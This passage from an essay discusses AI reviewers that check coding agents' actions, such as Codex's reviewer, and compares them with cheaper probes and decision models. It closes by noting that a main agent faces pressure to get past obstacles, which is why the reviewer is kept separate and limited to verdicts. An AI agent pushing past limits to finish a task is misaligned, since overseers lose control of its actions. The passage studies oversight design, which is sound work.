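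There is less evidence that a reviewer needs to be an agent to judge well. The job cancellations suggest that looking up missing facts could greatly help a checker, but in that experiment the researchers supplied the facts. Codex's reviewer had the most freedom to investigate and performed poorly, but that result is also inconclusive because no query could have revealed a limit that existed only in the user's mind.

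Reasoning also costs money, and the argument that an agent can always match a tool leaves this out. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. When the text already contains the relevant facts, a simple predictor may do nearly as well for much less money. This helps explain why companies are adopting probes and decision models while also adopting reviewing agents.

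The move to using agents as reviewers therefore supports Branwen's view of how a predictor may need to work, and Drexler's view that its task can stay narrow. Codex's reviewer can choose what to read, but its queries can't change anything and its job ends with a verdict. The reviewer would be less separate if a developer let it rewrite and run commands, or trained it with rewards for finished tasks. It would then face the same pressure to get past obstacles that led OpenAI to separate it from the main agent.
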